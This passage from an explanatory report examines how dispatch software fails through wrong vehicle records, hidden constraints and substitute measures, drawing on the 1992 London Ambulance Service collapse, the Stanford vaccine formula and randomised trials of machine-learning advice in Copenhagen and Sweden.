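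It is largely unknown how common such errors are. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, rated the quality of the evidence as low or very low, and only two of its 18 studies reported every measure of accuracy along with over-triage and under-triage. A service that installs a severity-weighted dispatch program today will probably not know how often its severity ratings are wrong.

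### When a wrong record changes the recommendation

Suppose ten ambulances are near an incident, each has a correct record with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all ten records are correct is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so about four times in ten the dispatcher is looking at a list with at least one mistake in it. For the whole list to be correct 95% of the time, each record would have to be correct about 99.5% of the time.

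Errors are often not independent, because a radio blackspot or a shift change can spoil several records at once. If ten vehicle records each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and are always all right or all wrong together, the whole list is wrong 5% of the time. The average number of wrong records is 0.5 whether or not the errors are independent, so a service that monitors only the average cannot tell frequent small errors from occasional failures of the whole list.

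Most wrong records make no difference to the recommendation. Suppose all ten ambulances are free, and the only possible error is that a free one appears busy. A program that proposes the nearest unit then recommends the wrong one only when the nearest ambulance is wrongly listed as busy. That happens 5% of the time, even though at least one of the ten records is wrong 40% of the time. The same holds for errors in travel times. In the earlier example, one estimate had to be more than eight minutes too low before the plan changed.

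The opposite error, a busy ambulance that appears free, behaves quite differently as a service fills up. Take 100 ambulances, and suppose that 5% of the busy ones appear free and that busy and free ones are equally likely to be near the patient:

| Ambulances really busy | Really free | Busy but shown as free | Chance that the nearest "free" ambulance is really busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 ÷ 52.5, about 5% |
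| 90 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 ÷ 14.5, about 31% |

The record-keeping is equally good in both rows, but the recommendation is six times as likely to be wrong in the second because so few ambulances are really free. A trial on a quiet day will therefore make the data look better than it is.

Staff also discover the error much more often when a busy crew is listed as free than when a free crew is listed as busy. A busy crew that gets a call will tell the dispatcher, losing perhaps a minute. But the dispatcher won't call a free crew that is listed as busy, and has no reason to suspect that a closer ambulance was available.

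### London, 26 and 27 October 1992

The best-documented case of bad input data is the failure of the London Ambulance Service's new dispatch system. The main source is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written by the chief executive of another ambulance service, an auditor and a former industrial conciliator. The London service then had 305 emergency ambulances and received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day.

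Its control room had worked on paper. Call-takers filled in forms, a conveyor belt carried them across the room, and allocators chose vehicles using radio reports and an "activation box" of forms, one for each vehicle. Under the new design, crews would report their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle, and a tracking system would report their position. The software would then propose the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could send it without involving an allocator.

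The design depended on near-perfect information about every vehicle. Months of partial trials had already shown that the information was nowhere near perfect:

- Crews dealing with a difficult incident forgot to press the button, or gave up after repeated transmission failures.
- Radio blackspots blocked reports, and the channels jammed at shift changes when everybody logged on at once.
- Crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.
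- A terminal could show one status while the control room's screen showed another.
- An error in a formula made the software fail to identify every 53rd vehicle, a fault that the suppliers corrected only in October 1992.

Managers blamed deliberate misuse by crews. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this, and thought any misuse probably caused no more trouble than the transmission problems did.

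Until 26 October, staff had compensated for errors in the data. The software recorded calls and printed them out, and in each of London's three divisions an allocator worked beside a radio operator and a dispatcher. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override a poor recommendation.

At 07:00 that Monday the service put the full design into operation. It stopped using the paper forms and activation boxes, rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and merged the three divisions into one London-wide operation. Staff were to use only the computer's proposed allocations and minimise voice contact with crews. The software had not changed in any relevant way in the preceding weeks, but staff were now less able to correct it. Because the service moved to London-wide working at the same time, it is impossible to say how much of the failure came from this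 reduced ability alone.

While the morning was quiet, people coped. Then, as South West Thames Regional Health Authority describes it, the problems began to feed one another:

1. As incidents increased, more vehicles had a wrong position or status in the computer, and allocators were less able to spot and correct the errors.
2. The software made wrong allocations. It sent several vehicles to one incident, or passed over a closer ambulance for a more distant one.
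3. Inconsistent reports produced exception messages, each asking a person to sort out a discrepancy. Incidents that already had an ambulance went back on the waiting list if the crew's status reports were incomplete.
4. The growing lists slowed the software. With fewer vehicles apparently free nearby, it also had to search further away, which took more computing. Unanswered exception messages generated more exception messages, and older ones scrolled off the top of the screen.
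5. Patients waited longer and rang again. There were too few call-takers for the extra calls, and the average time to answer peaked at around ten minutes.
6. Crews arrived late, faced angry members of the public, and grew frustrated. That may have led more of them to press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which put more wrong records into the computer.

Step 4 is why the system did not recover by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 new exception messages arrive each hour, that staff can clear 50, and that every two messages left waiting generate one more each hour. If the backlog is ten, 45 messages arrive in the next hour and staff catch up, but if it is 30, 55 arrive and they fall further behind, even though outside conditions are the same. The tipping point is a backlog of 20, and a slower computer lowers it because staff can clear fewer messages.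 At one stage somebody cleared the whole exception queue to speed the system up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

The service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than its October average, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy. The number of calls was 6% above average after the inquiry team adjusted for the extra repeat calls. Most of the apparent increase in calls came from unidentified duplicates and from people asking where their ambulance was.

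With less talk on the radio, more of the computer's instructions reached the vehicles. But many of those instructions were wrong, and the conversations that used to correct them had stopped.

The inquiry team concluded that on these days "the computer system itself did not fail in a technical sense". It had done what its designers intended, but the design had fatal flaws. However, the service also had 81 fault reports outstanding on 26 October. It had classed two of them as severe, and one of those concerned the decoding of vehicle status. The allocation program also sometimes failed to identify the nearest vehicle because of faults in the program itself, though the team believed that wrong positions and statuses caused most of the bad allocations. On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to its earlier mixture of computer and paper, which worked reasonably well until the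 software crashed for an unrelated reason on 4 November.

Accounts of the failure often include a death toll, but the commonly repeated figure of 20 has no good support. *Safety failure* (Anderson, 1998) repeats a belief that the failure caused about 20 deaths and gives no source for the number. The inquiry team wrote in February 1993 that no coroner's court had found that an ambulance's late arrival caused a death, and asked the media to make this clear. On 25 February, Lord Desai told the House of Lords of a press report that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown (Hansard, 1993). The figure of 20 deaths may have come from this count of inquests. The delays may still have caused deaths, because a coroner would need evidence that the patient would have lived had the ambulance come sooner.

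### Checks and what they cost

London's exception messages, which served as a check on the data, helped to bring the system down. Suppose a service handles 1,500 calls a day and receives four status reports per call, or 6,000 reports in total. If 5% fail the check and each takes a person two minutes to resolve, staff spend ten hours a day resolving them, mostly during the busiest hours. London's software also listed the messages without any order of priority.

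Most wrong records don't affect the next recommendation, so a better design would interrupt a person only for those that might. It could do so when a vehicle with a doubtful record is among the nearest three to a waiting patient, and leave other doubtful records until later. However, a free ambulance wrongly recorded as busy and far away might not be among those three, so the error could go unnoticed while the patient waits.

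Plausibility checks compare a record with what is physically possible or with another record. A vehicle cannot move 20 kilometres in a minute, and a crew whose status is "at hospital" should not be moving along a motorway. Software can also compare a street name with the phone's position, which would catch many of the errors that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a street two miles away usually lies well outside the phone's search area. The check takes only milliseconds, but false alarms take up the call-taker's time. When a daughter rings about her mother across town, for example, the call-taker has to spend several seconds establishing that both locations are right.

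A time stamp such as "position received four minutes ago" takes a dispatcher only a moment to read, but the service has to decide what the software should do with an old record. If the software removes the vehicle from the list, the dispatcher has no record of it at all. If the vehicle stays on the list, its distance may be wrong by kilometres. It is better to list it with a range, such as "three to eight minutes away", which shows the uncertainty and lets the dispatcher decide whether the difference is worth a radio call.

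Speech recognition can also display its uncertainty. *TRIDENT* proposes a confidence flag to prompt the dispatcher to listen to the audio instead of relying on the transcript. Because a twenty-second passage takes about twenty seconds to hear, the flag is practical only if it appears on a minority of calls, and it may appear more often than that when callers have strong accents or there is heavy noise. Choosing a more accurate model adds much less delay. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the typical wait was 1.85 seconds for Whisper-1 and 0.36 seconds for a faster system.

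Reading the address back to the caller is probably the best defence against a misheard street. If it takes ten seconds and a wrong address adds a ten-minute delay, it saves time on average whenever more than one address in 60 is wrong. It works because callers usually know where they are and can correct a mistake, but some callers can't. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of automated voice agents, makes this point about confirmation codes, noting that someone who hears a wrong code cannot detect the error from context. A visitor who has just read a half-hidden street sign has much the same problem, and a caller who is whispering may not be able to answer at all.

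Dispatchers can also confirm a vehicle's status by voice. If a radio check takes 20 seconds and sending an unavailable ambulance wastes three minutes, the check saves time on average when the chance of error is above 11%. In the earlier table, the chance was about 5% with half the fleet busy, so the check would add more time than it saved. With 90% busy, the chance was 31%, and the 20-second check would avoid an average delay of almost a minute per call. However, the radio channel is also most crowded then. Dispatchers can instead send the instruction first and ask the crew to acknowledge it, which avoids delaying the patient when the record is right but still uses the channel.

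None of these checks finds a free ambulance that appears busy, because nobody thinks to call it. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team suggested that, in an early phase of any new system, allocators should choose vehicles from the screen and a radio operator should announce each job on an open channel, in case a nearer crew about to become free could get there sooner.

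## Constraints that the system or its users cannot see

A hidden constraint is a real limit on what can or should be done that is either missing from the software or present in it but invisible to the operator. Such a constraint can make a recommendation wrong even when every record is accurate. For example, the software may recommend an ambulance that is free, fully crewed and where the screen shows it, but whose crew lacks a drug the patient needs or whose route crosses a bridge that closed an hour ago.

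Dispatchers often know about constraints that are missing from the software, such as a crew having no paramedic that night or ten ambulances queuing outside a hospital. The software may also apply constraints that dispatchers cannot see, such as a cut-off, an excluded group or a contractual rule, because it shows them only the options that remain.

Suppose a woman at home has had a suspected stroke and needs to get to hospital. Three vehicles are free, and the software ranks them by arrival time:

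| | Arrives after | Can carry her | Position on the dispatcher's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response car | 5 minutes | No | First |
| Private ambulance | 6 minutes | Yes | Not listed |
| Service's own ambulance | 9 minutes | Yes | Second |

Every recorded fact is correct, and the response car is the fastest. But if the dispatcher sends it alone and the service's ambulance goes to another call, the patient may wait another twenty minutes for transport. An experienced dispatcher will see this and send the ambulance instead.

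The program removes a private ambulance before ranking the others because the company that owns it has a contract to cover only the next district. Dispatchers will not learn of this exclusion from experience. The rule may be sensible, since the next district pays for that cover, but dispatchers cannot ask for an exception because they cannot see the rule.

### Measures that stand in for benefit

Arrival time in this example is a substitute measure, a quantity that a service can record and its software optimises in place of benefit to the patient. It is often a reasonable choice, because nobody can measure the benefit before the ambulance leaves. It becomes a problem when an option improves the measure without helping the patient.

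England's ambulance services had this problem for years without an algorithm causing it. Their target was to reach the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and the arrival of any vehicle counted. NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) describes services sending three or even four vehicles to one call to make sure they met the target. Across the country, one vehicle in four was stood down before it arrived. Turner (2017), in *The Ambulance Response Programme*, also describes vehicles being sent before anyone knew what was wrong, and long waits for a vehicle that could carry the patient. The recorded response time did not include those waits. According to *What's next for England's ambulance services*, a paramedic in a response car could spend a whole day driving between calls without reaching anyone.

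NHS England changed the measure in 2017 so that the clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives. It cited an analysis suggesting that up to 750,000 queued calls a year would then get an immediate response. That figure was a forecast in the reform's announcement, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the old target did. The behaviour the old target encouraged is well documented, and a program given that target would have reproduced it more consistently than people did.

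Models trained on past records have substitute measures too. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, describe the Swedish risk score for waiting patients. It combines the predicted chances of four outcomes:

- abnormal findings when the ambulance crew first examines the patient (weight 4)
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
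- treatment by the ambulance crew (weight 1)
- admission to hospital within 72 hours, or death within 30 days (weight 1)

Some of the four measures depend on more than illness. A frail man who lives alone may be admitted to hospital when a man with the same infection and a family at home is not. None of the measures captures how much an earlier ambulance would help, so a patient no treatment could save may score very high. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may be imperfect, so they judged the tool mainly by a separate score based on patients' vital signs.

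A substitute measure can also disadvantage a whole group. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* (2020) cites a 2019 study of hospital software that used past spending on a patient's care to estimate how sick the patient was. Black patients tended to spend less than equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated their needs, even though the spending records could all have been accurate.

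### A critical-care dispatch desk in Wales

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what dispatch software leaves out, although the dispatch desk it describes does not yet have a recommendation system. The desk, the Critical Care Hub in Cwmbran, sends specialist teams by helicopter or car to give intensive care at the scene. A critical care clinician and an allocator monitor emergency calls from the whole of Wales, nearly 2,000 a day, and send a team to about 15. The ordinary ambulance service deals with every call in any case.

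A researcher spent more than 50 hours at the hub, including five shift handovers, and about 50 more in meetings and discussions. The researcher also spent 22 hours on structured observation over three day shifts and two night shifts, using pen and paper to classify each exchange by its purpose. Ethical rules required the researcher to observe from where the screens were unreadable, so these observations are better evidence of what staff told each other than of what they read.

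Wilson and colleagues identified three main decisions:

1. *View.* Staff decide whether to open a call on the basis of one line in a list, which gives a code for the type of incident, a location, an approximate age and a short note. They open more than half of all calls.
2. *Interrogate.* They decide whether to seek information from the scene by listening to the call, ringing back or speaking to a crew. Fewer than 2% of calls reach the level of detail that this provides.
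3. *Dispatch.* The clinician decides whether to send a team, which happens in fewer than 1% of calls. In rare cases staff skip the second step to save time.

By the third decision, staff are combining the caller's account with the weather, the skills of any nearby ambulance crew, and their estimate of when each team will be free. They also consider which hospitals are short of capacity and which teams have had equipment trouble that day. Much of this information exists only on paper or in somebody's memory. Official records of a crew's skills and equipment often differ from what the crew actually has.

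The two colleagues keep this knowledge current by talking. They communicated with each other or with outsiders about every two minutes, most often to share updates on the general situation. They gave each other about three times as many of these updates as they asked for.

Staff were reluctant to have software propose dispatches directly. They felt they could oversee a proposal properly only if they had reviewed the information from the scene themselves, which would remove much of the time saved. At a minimum, they wanted to see the reasoning and the source, including whether the person quoted was a paramedic, a bystander or the patient. They could question a colleague's judgement in a few words, but expected software to give long explanations that were hard to challenge. They also doubted that it could ask the right follow-up question. For instance, a clinician who hears a baby crying during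 a call about a choking child will immediately ask whether that baby is the patient.

These were opinions about a tool that nobody had built, from people with an interest in continuing to make the decision themselves. The fear of long-winded explanations is easy to test and may already be out of date. The point about missing information is much stronger because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. No program can account for a team's faulty ventilator if nobody has recorded the fault.

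Past dispatches are also poor training data for such a program. A justified dispatch can look like a wasted journey in the records if the team gave no critical care. The patient may have died before treatment could start, or needed specialist monitoring on the way to hospital. Patients who should have had a team but didn't get one are hard to find in the records. The right threshold for opening a call also changes with the workload, because time spent on one call is unavailable for the others.

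Wilson and colleagues propose showing a simple score beside each call in the existing list, to help staff decide which calls to open. The score would use data already in the system, and clinicians could check a small sample of scores every shift. A needlessly high score would waste a few seconds, but a low score for a very sick patient would be more serious because staff might never open the call. An earlier feature let call-takers flag calls for the hub, but the service removed it because it produced too many false alarms and missed too many suitable patients.

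### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which of its staff would get the first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The formula selected seven of more than 1,300 residents, who are doctors in specialist training, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020). Many residents regularly treated COVID-19 patients, but some senior doctors who were working from home qualified ahead of them.

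The vaccine algorithm that Stanford's leaders blamed was a set of rules written by people, with no machine learning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reproduces a slide of it, which the hospital confirmed. Each employee got a score between 0 and 3.48, and employees with higher scores had priority. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists the inputs. The formula gave points for being young (about 25 or under) or old (about 65 or over). It also gave points for the prevalence of COVID-19 in the employee's role and department, the percentage of positive tests there, and the role's share of all tests at the hospital. State public health guidelines also counted.

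The residents' low scores have two explanations. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that, according to the residents, they had no assigned "location", such as a particular nursing unit, and so received zero points. They also missed out on the points for age, which went to people either younger or much older than a doctor of 29.

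Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, emphasised age. She wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders had not recognised that almost none would be in the first 5,000. Both explanations may be true, but the published accounts do not include individual scores, so readers cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

Under both explanations, the records were accurate. The ages were right, and a blank location accurately described somebody who moves between units. The mistake was to assume that people without a fixed unit had no exposure.

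Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who led the spending study, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the formula seemed to put too much weight on the risk of becoming ill, as opposed to the risk of infection at work. Changing the weights might not have been enough, though his criticism is fair. If the residents were right that they had scored zero for exposure, a larger weight would still have given them zero and put them further behind colleagues with a fixed unit.

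The residents could have explained this, but none of them helped design the formula. The journalist Karen Hao said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that staff also had no way to give feedback once it was in use. The cut-off at 5,000 doses was known, but nobody could see its effect on residents from the formula alone. Counting the selected staff by job would have revealed that effect in minutes.

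Stanford's leaders may have known about the error before vaccinations began. The chief residents wrote that Stanford had identified it on Tuesday, three days earlier. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to comment on that, but said that lists meant for review had been published and treated as final.

After a protest, Stanford dropped the formula and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. More than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated by the following Monday night. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco had from the start put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into one priority group. Such a rule ignores differences in age and health within the group, but it is based directly on where people work.

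### Can every constraint go into the model?

An engineer might reply that all these cases involve unfinished models, and that the constraints would no longer be hidden if a service added crew skills, road closures and hospital queues to the software. This is true of many constraints. For example, a programmer can rule out an unsuitable pairing by fixing $x_{ij}$ at 0 in the assignment formula. Whether a vehicle can carry a patient hardly ever changes, so a service has little excuse for leaving it out.

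Other limits change by the hour, and each one added to the software can become outdated. If nobody deletes a road closure after a flood recedes, the software will keep passing over the nearest ambulance because it still treats the road as closed.

Wilson and colleagues judge that entering every such change would be too burdensome. Their own counts suggest a lighter load, at least on average. The two staff members gave each other about ten situation updates an hour, which would take about five minutes to type at 30 seconds each. However, the counts include only what staff said aloud, and updates presumably bunch together when several teams are out and the desk has least time to type.

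Rare cases are harder to handle. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 unusual circumstances each affect one call in 100,000. A service with 1,500 calls a day would encounter each one about once every two months, which hardly justifies writing and testing a rule for it. Together, though, the 200 would affect about three calls a day. Developers would also have to think of each one in advance, and past records would contain few examples to test against.

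Conflicting goals are a different problem because more facts won't resolve them, just as facts couldn't determine the weight $w$ in the assignment example. Sehgal pointed out that giving weight to the risk of severe illness ranks younger staff lower, while giving weight to direct care of COVID-19 patients ranks other people lower, perhaps at the expense of fairness.

Agreeing on principles doesn't guarantee rules that follow them. In *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue that the national recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines in the United States violated the advisory committee's own principles, which were to maximise benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities. In one phase, for example, the only criterion for identifying people at high risk of death was being at least 75. Parker and colleagues think an ethical framework that recognised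 the trade-offs between principles might have prevented such mistakes.

Adding constraints also makes it more likely that no option satisfies them all. Suppose three ambulances are near a patient, and each has a 90% chance of meeting any given rule, independently of the others. The chance that none of the three meets every rule is

$$(1 - 0.9^{n})^{3}$$

where $n$ is the number of rules. It is about 7% with five rules, 28% with ten and 68% with twenty. A program that treats every rule as absolute will then return an empty list for many patients who still need an ambulance.

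The usual solution is to turn some rules into penalties, so that the program can always find a least bad option. Guigues and colleagues did this for sending a basic crew where an advanced one would be better. But if the screen shows only the recommended option, the dispatcher cannot tell that it breaks a rule, even though the rule is in the model.

### Showing the limits on the screen

No model includes every constraint, so the software should at least show which ones it leaves out. Dispatchers can see what to check from a line such as "ranked by arrival time; hospital queues not included". As with doubtful records, the software should display this warning only when it could affect the choice. A service can also state the limits in its procedures, as in the Swedish trial, where dispatchers were told to exclude cases that logistics would decide.

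The screen can also show why a vehicle was excluded. The dispatcher needs this only for vehicles that would otherwise have ranked above the proposed one, and showing it for every vehicle would be too much for staff who are already short of screen space. The Welsh list holds 100 to 250 calls, and fewer than 50 fit on the screen at once. For the woman with the suspected stroke, the screen would show one line: "private ambulance, 6 minutes, outside contract area". The dispatcher could then ring the company or a manager, or decide that saving three minutes isn't worth the call.

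When no option satisfies all the rules, the software should display a "no suitable option" message with the nearest alternatives and the rule each one breaks. Suppose a patient needs an advanced crew within 15 minutes, and the service doesn't send crews on new jobs in the last half hour of a shift. One ambulance is eight minutes away but has a basic crew. Another has an advanced crew but is 22 minutes away. A third is ten minutes away with an advanced crew whose shift ends in 20 minutes. The dispatcher can radio that crew to ask whether they will stay on, which the software could not have known from its records.

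The message is useful only if it is uncommon. If it appeared on 28% of calls, as in the ten-rule example, dispatchers would soon learn to click past it. The service therefore has to decide which rules are absolute and which are preferences, and show the message only when every available vehicle breaks an absolute rule.

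## What happened when dispatchers were given machine advice

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct recommendation, such as when a dispatcher gets a correct warning of cardiac arrest but continues to treat the call as a faint. Rejecting wrong recommendations is not under-reliance, however often it happens. Nobody in the control room can tell at the time whether a recommendation is right, so researchers have to find out later what was wrong with the patient and compare that with what the software recommended and what the dispatcher did.

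Two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden, have tested software that advises dispatchers during live emergency calls. In both, a computer randomly selected the calls in which the dispatcher would see the advice.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year, which nurses and paramedics answer. When they recognise a cardiac arrest, they tell the caller how to give chest compressions and send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation, according to Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. But arrests make up only about 1% of calls, and each of the roughly 65 dispatchers gets 10 to 20 a year.

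In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that transcribes the call and, every second, recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. The probability rises if the caller says that the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller then mentions blue lips. Once it passes a threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. An earlier version also used background noise, but a passing bus or a dragged chair could set it off, so the developers restricted the model to words.

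The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. It randomised calls rather than dispatchers or patients, and included only calls that the model flagged as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group of calls, while in the other the computer recorded it without displaying it. The same dispatchers handled both groups, and they could not tell a call with a hidden alert from one that had not triggered an alert.

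Server failures kept the model from hearing a quarter of all calls. It processed the other 169,049, and the computer randomised 5,242 of them. The researchers then checked these against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and kept only the confirmed arrests. They also dropped calls that could not test recognition, such as those where somebody had started resuscitation before ringing. That left 654 calls:

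| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). The 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from about 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better, so the trial is compatible with either no benefit or one that most ambulance services would welcome.

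### Why a more sensitive model made so little difference

The model flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Dispatchers would not necessarily close that gap with the model's help, because it mostly detected arrests they were going to recognise anyway.

An earlier study of the same model shows the overlap. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, ran it on recordings from 2014, which included 918 arrests:

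| | Model flagged the arrest | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 655 | 10 |
| Dispatcher missed it | 117 | 136 |

The model recognized nearly all the cardiac arrests that the dispatchers recognized, and a little under half of those they missed. Both missed the arrest in the remaining 136 calls. A caller who is in another room, or who mistakes a dying person's gasps for breathing, may never say the words that would reveal the arrest, which leaves both the dispatcher and the model with little evidence.

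The trial could only include arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a ten-point difference, which is more than the alerts could have achieved even if dispatchers had followed every one. They took that figure from the 2019 comparison of the model with dispatchers. If the alerts had led dispatchers to catch half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, the trial would have had about a two in three chance of detecting the improvement, according to a standard power calculation.

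The timings are better evidence that the alerts had little influence, because dispatchers could have been faster in nearly every call. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. Dispatchers seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were convinced themselves, whether or not they saw an alert.

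The trial may have hidden some of the alerts' benefit because the same dispatchers worked in both groups. A dispatcher who learned from the alerts to listen for certain answers would also have done better on calls without alerts. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this, but the trial offers no way to measure it.

### How often an alert was right

Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were for confirmed cardiac arrests (the positive predictive value). The model flagged 85.0% of arrests (sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other calls (a specificity of 97.4%), but arrests made up only 0.66% of all calls, so false alerts outnumbered correct ones.

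$$\frac{0.850 \times 0.0066}{0.850 \times 0.0066 + 0.026 \times 0.9934} = \frac{0.00561}{0.00561 + 0.02583} \approx 0.178$$

The model correctly classifies 97.4% of calls that don't involve a cardiac arrest, but there are about 150 such calls for every cardiac arrest, so false alerts outnumber true ones by more than four to one.

Reducing false alerts would improve the model's positive predictive value most. If the model flagged 1.3% of calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest instead of 2.6%, the value would rise to 30%. If its false alert rate stayed the same but it detected every arrest, the value would rise only to about 20%. Dispatchers had lower sensitivity than the model but reached 55.8% because they wrongly suspected an arrest in only 0.4% of other calls.

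The developers had favoured sensitivity because they judged that a missed arrest does more harm than a false alarm. That is true of a single call, but an alert only helps if the dispatcher acts on it, and every false alert gives the dispatcher a reason not to. The model was designed in 2018 and trained on recordings from 2014, so a current system could well produce far fewer false alerts, though it would still have to pick out one arrest for every 150 other calls.

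### Was it unreasonable to ignore the alerts?

Only 17.8% of alerts were correct, so a dispatcher who dismissed every alert would have been right more than 80% of the time. Acting on an alert is still worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest is more than about 4.6 times as bad as sending a full response to somebody who doesn't need it, and most people would put the ratio much higher.

The alerts that mattered to a dispatcher's decision were those that contradicted the dispatcher, so the 17.8% figure, which covers all alerts, is the wrong one to use. Many of the true alerts told dispatchers something they already knew or were about to work out, and many of the false ones concerned patients to whom they were sending a full response anyway.

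Blomberg and colleagues give the numbers needed to estimate how often those were right. Dispatchers missed 54 of the 654 arrests, 22 with the alert on the screen and 32 with it hidden. If every alert had appeared and every dispatcher had obeyed, they would have recognised all 54. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 patients who were not in arrest and had received something less. If those two groups roughly make up the alerts that contradicted the dispatcher, such an alert was right in

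$$\frac{54}{54 + 1{,}519} \approx 3.4\%$$

of cases, or about one in 29.

The 1,519 extra responses, about three a day for the whole region, would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. If recognition during the call raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points (an invented figure), full compliance would have saved two or three lives in 16 months, with more than 500 extra responses for each life saved. A service with idle ambulances should probably accept that. If patients are already waiting, some of those responses will delay help to people who need it, and full compliance could do more harm than good.

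Zicari and colleagues suggest that letting dispatchers ignore alerts can be expected to lead to more deaths than requiring them to follow the alerts. They base this on the model's higher sensitivity, which covers only patients in cardiac arrest, so they leave out everyone else who needs an ambulance. They may still be right, but sensitivity alone is not enough to establish it.

Dispatchers could also check an alert without sending a full response. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), the protocol told them to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. If that takes ten seconds, following up 29 contradictory alerts takes less than five minutes in total and might find one arrest. Ignoring an alert without asking is therefore hard to justify. It is reasonable to dismiss an alert after asking and getting a convincing answer, even though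 this will sometimes count as under-reliance afterwards.

Dispatchers will not find every missed cardiac arrest by asking the caller again about consciousness and breathing. In the 2019 study, they had already asked about consciousness in 87% of the calls where only the model recognised the arrest, and about breathing in 93%. Asking again helps only if the caller answers differently, perhaps because the patient has got worse or the dispatcher asks the caller to watch the chest.

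It is not clear why the alerts had so little effect. Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's investigators, suspect that dispatchers did not trust the alerts. They note that there were many false alarms and that the screen did not show which words had triggered an alert or how confident the model was. They suggest highlighting those words so that dispatchers could see whether the model had picked up something important. But they also cite experiments, none of which tested the Copenhagen alerts, in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model and made its errors harder to notice. Alerts with explanations were not tested in Copenhagen.

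Dispatchers had also had little chance to learn when to trust the model over their own judgment. Their training consisted of hour-long sessions at four staff meetings and a month in which every alert appeared, and Blomberg and colleagues now think they should have provided more. During the trial, dispatchers saw 2,581 alerts, or about 40 each, of which roughly 33 were false. Judging by the group with hidden alerts, about 30 of all the alerts shown, fewer than one for every two dispatchers, concerned a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher would otherwise have missed. Ambulance crews had no structured way of reporting back what they found, so a dispatcher who wrongly dismissed an alert might never find out.

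The region put the software into routine use in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a brochure from the regional authority that runs the service, calls it permanent decision support, under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". Freddy Lippert, the service's director and an author of the trial, says in the brochure that the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more cardiac arrests. This fairly describes what the model can detect, but the trial did not find that dispatchers recognised more arrests because of the software.

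### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

The Swedish trial, called MADLAD, instead tested advice on which patient should get the next free ambulance when two or more are waiting. Spangler and colleagues began the trial in Uppsala in February 2021, added Västmanland in June 2024, and published the results in March 2026. The two regions have about 500,000 inhabitants and at most 32 ambulances on duty.

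All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. This limited the danger if the software was wrong. It also made sense for these dispatch centres, which usually keep one ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so queues form among the less urgent ones.

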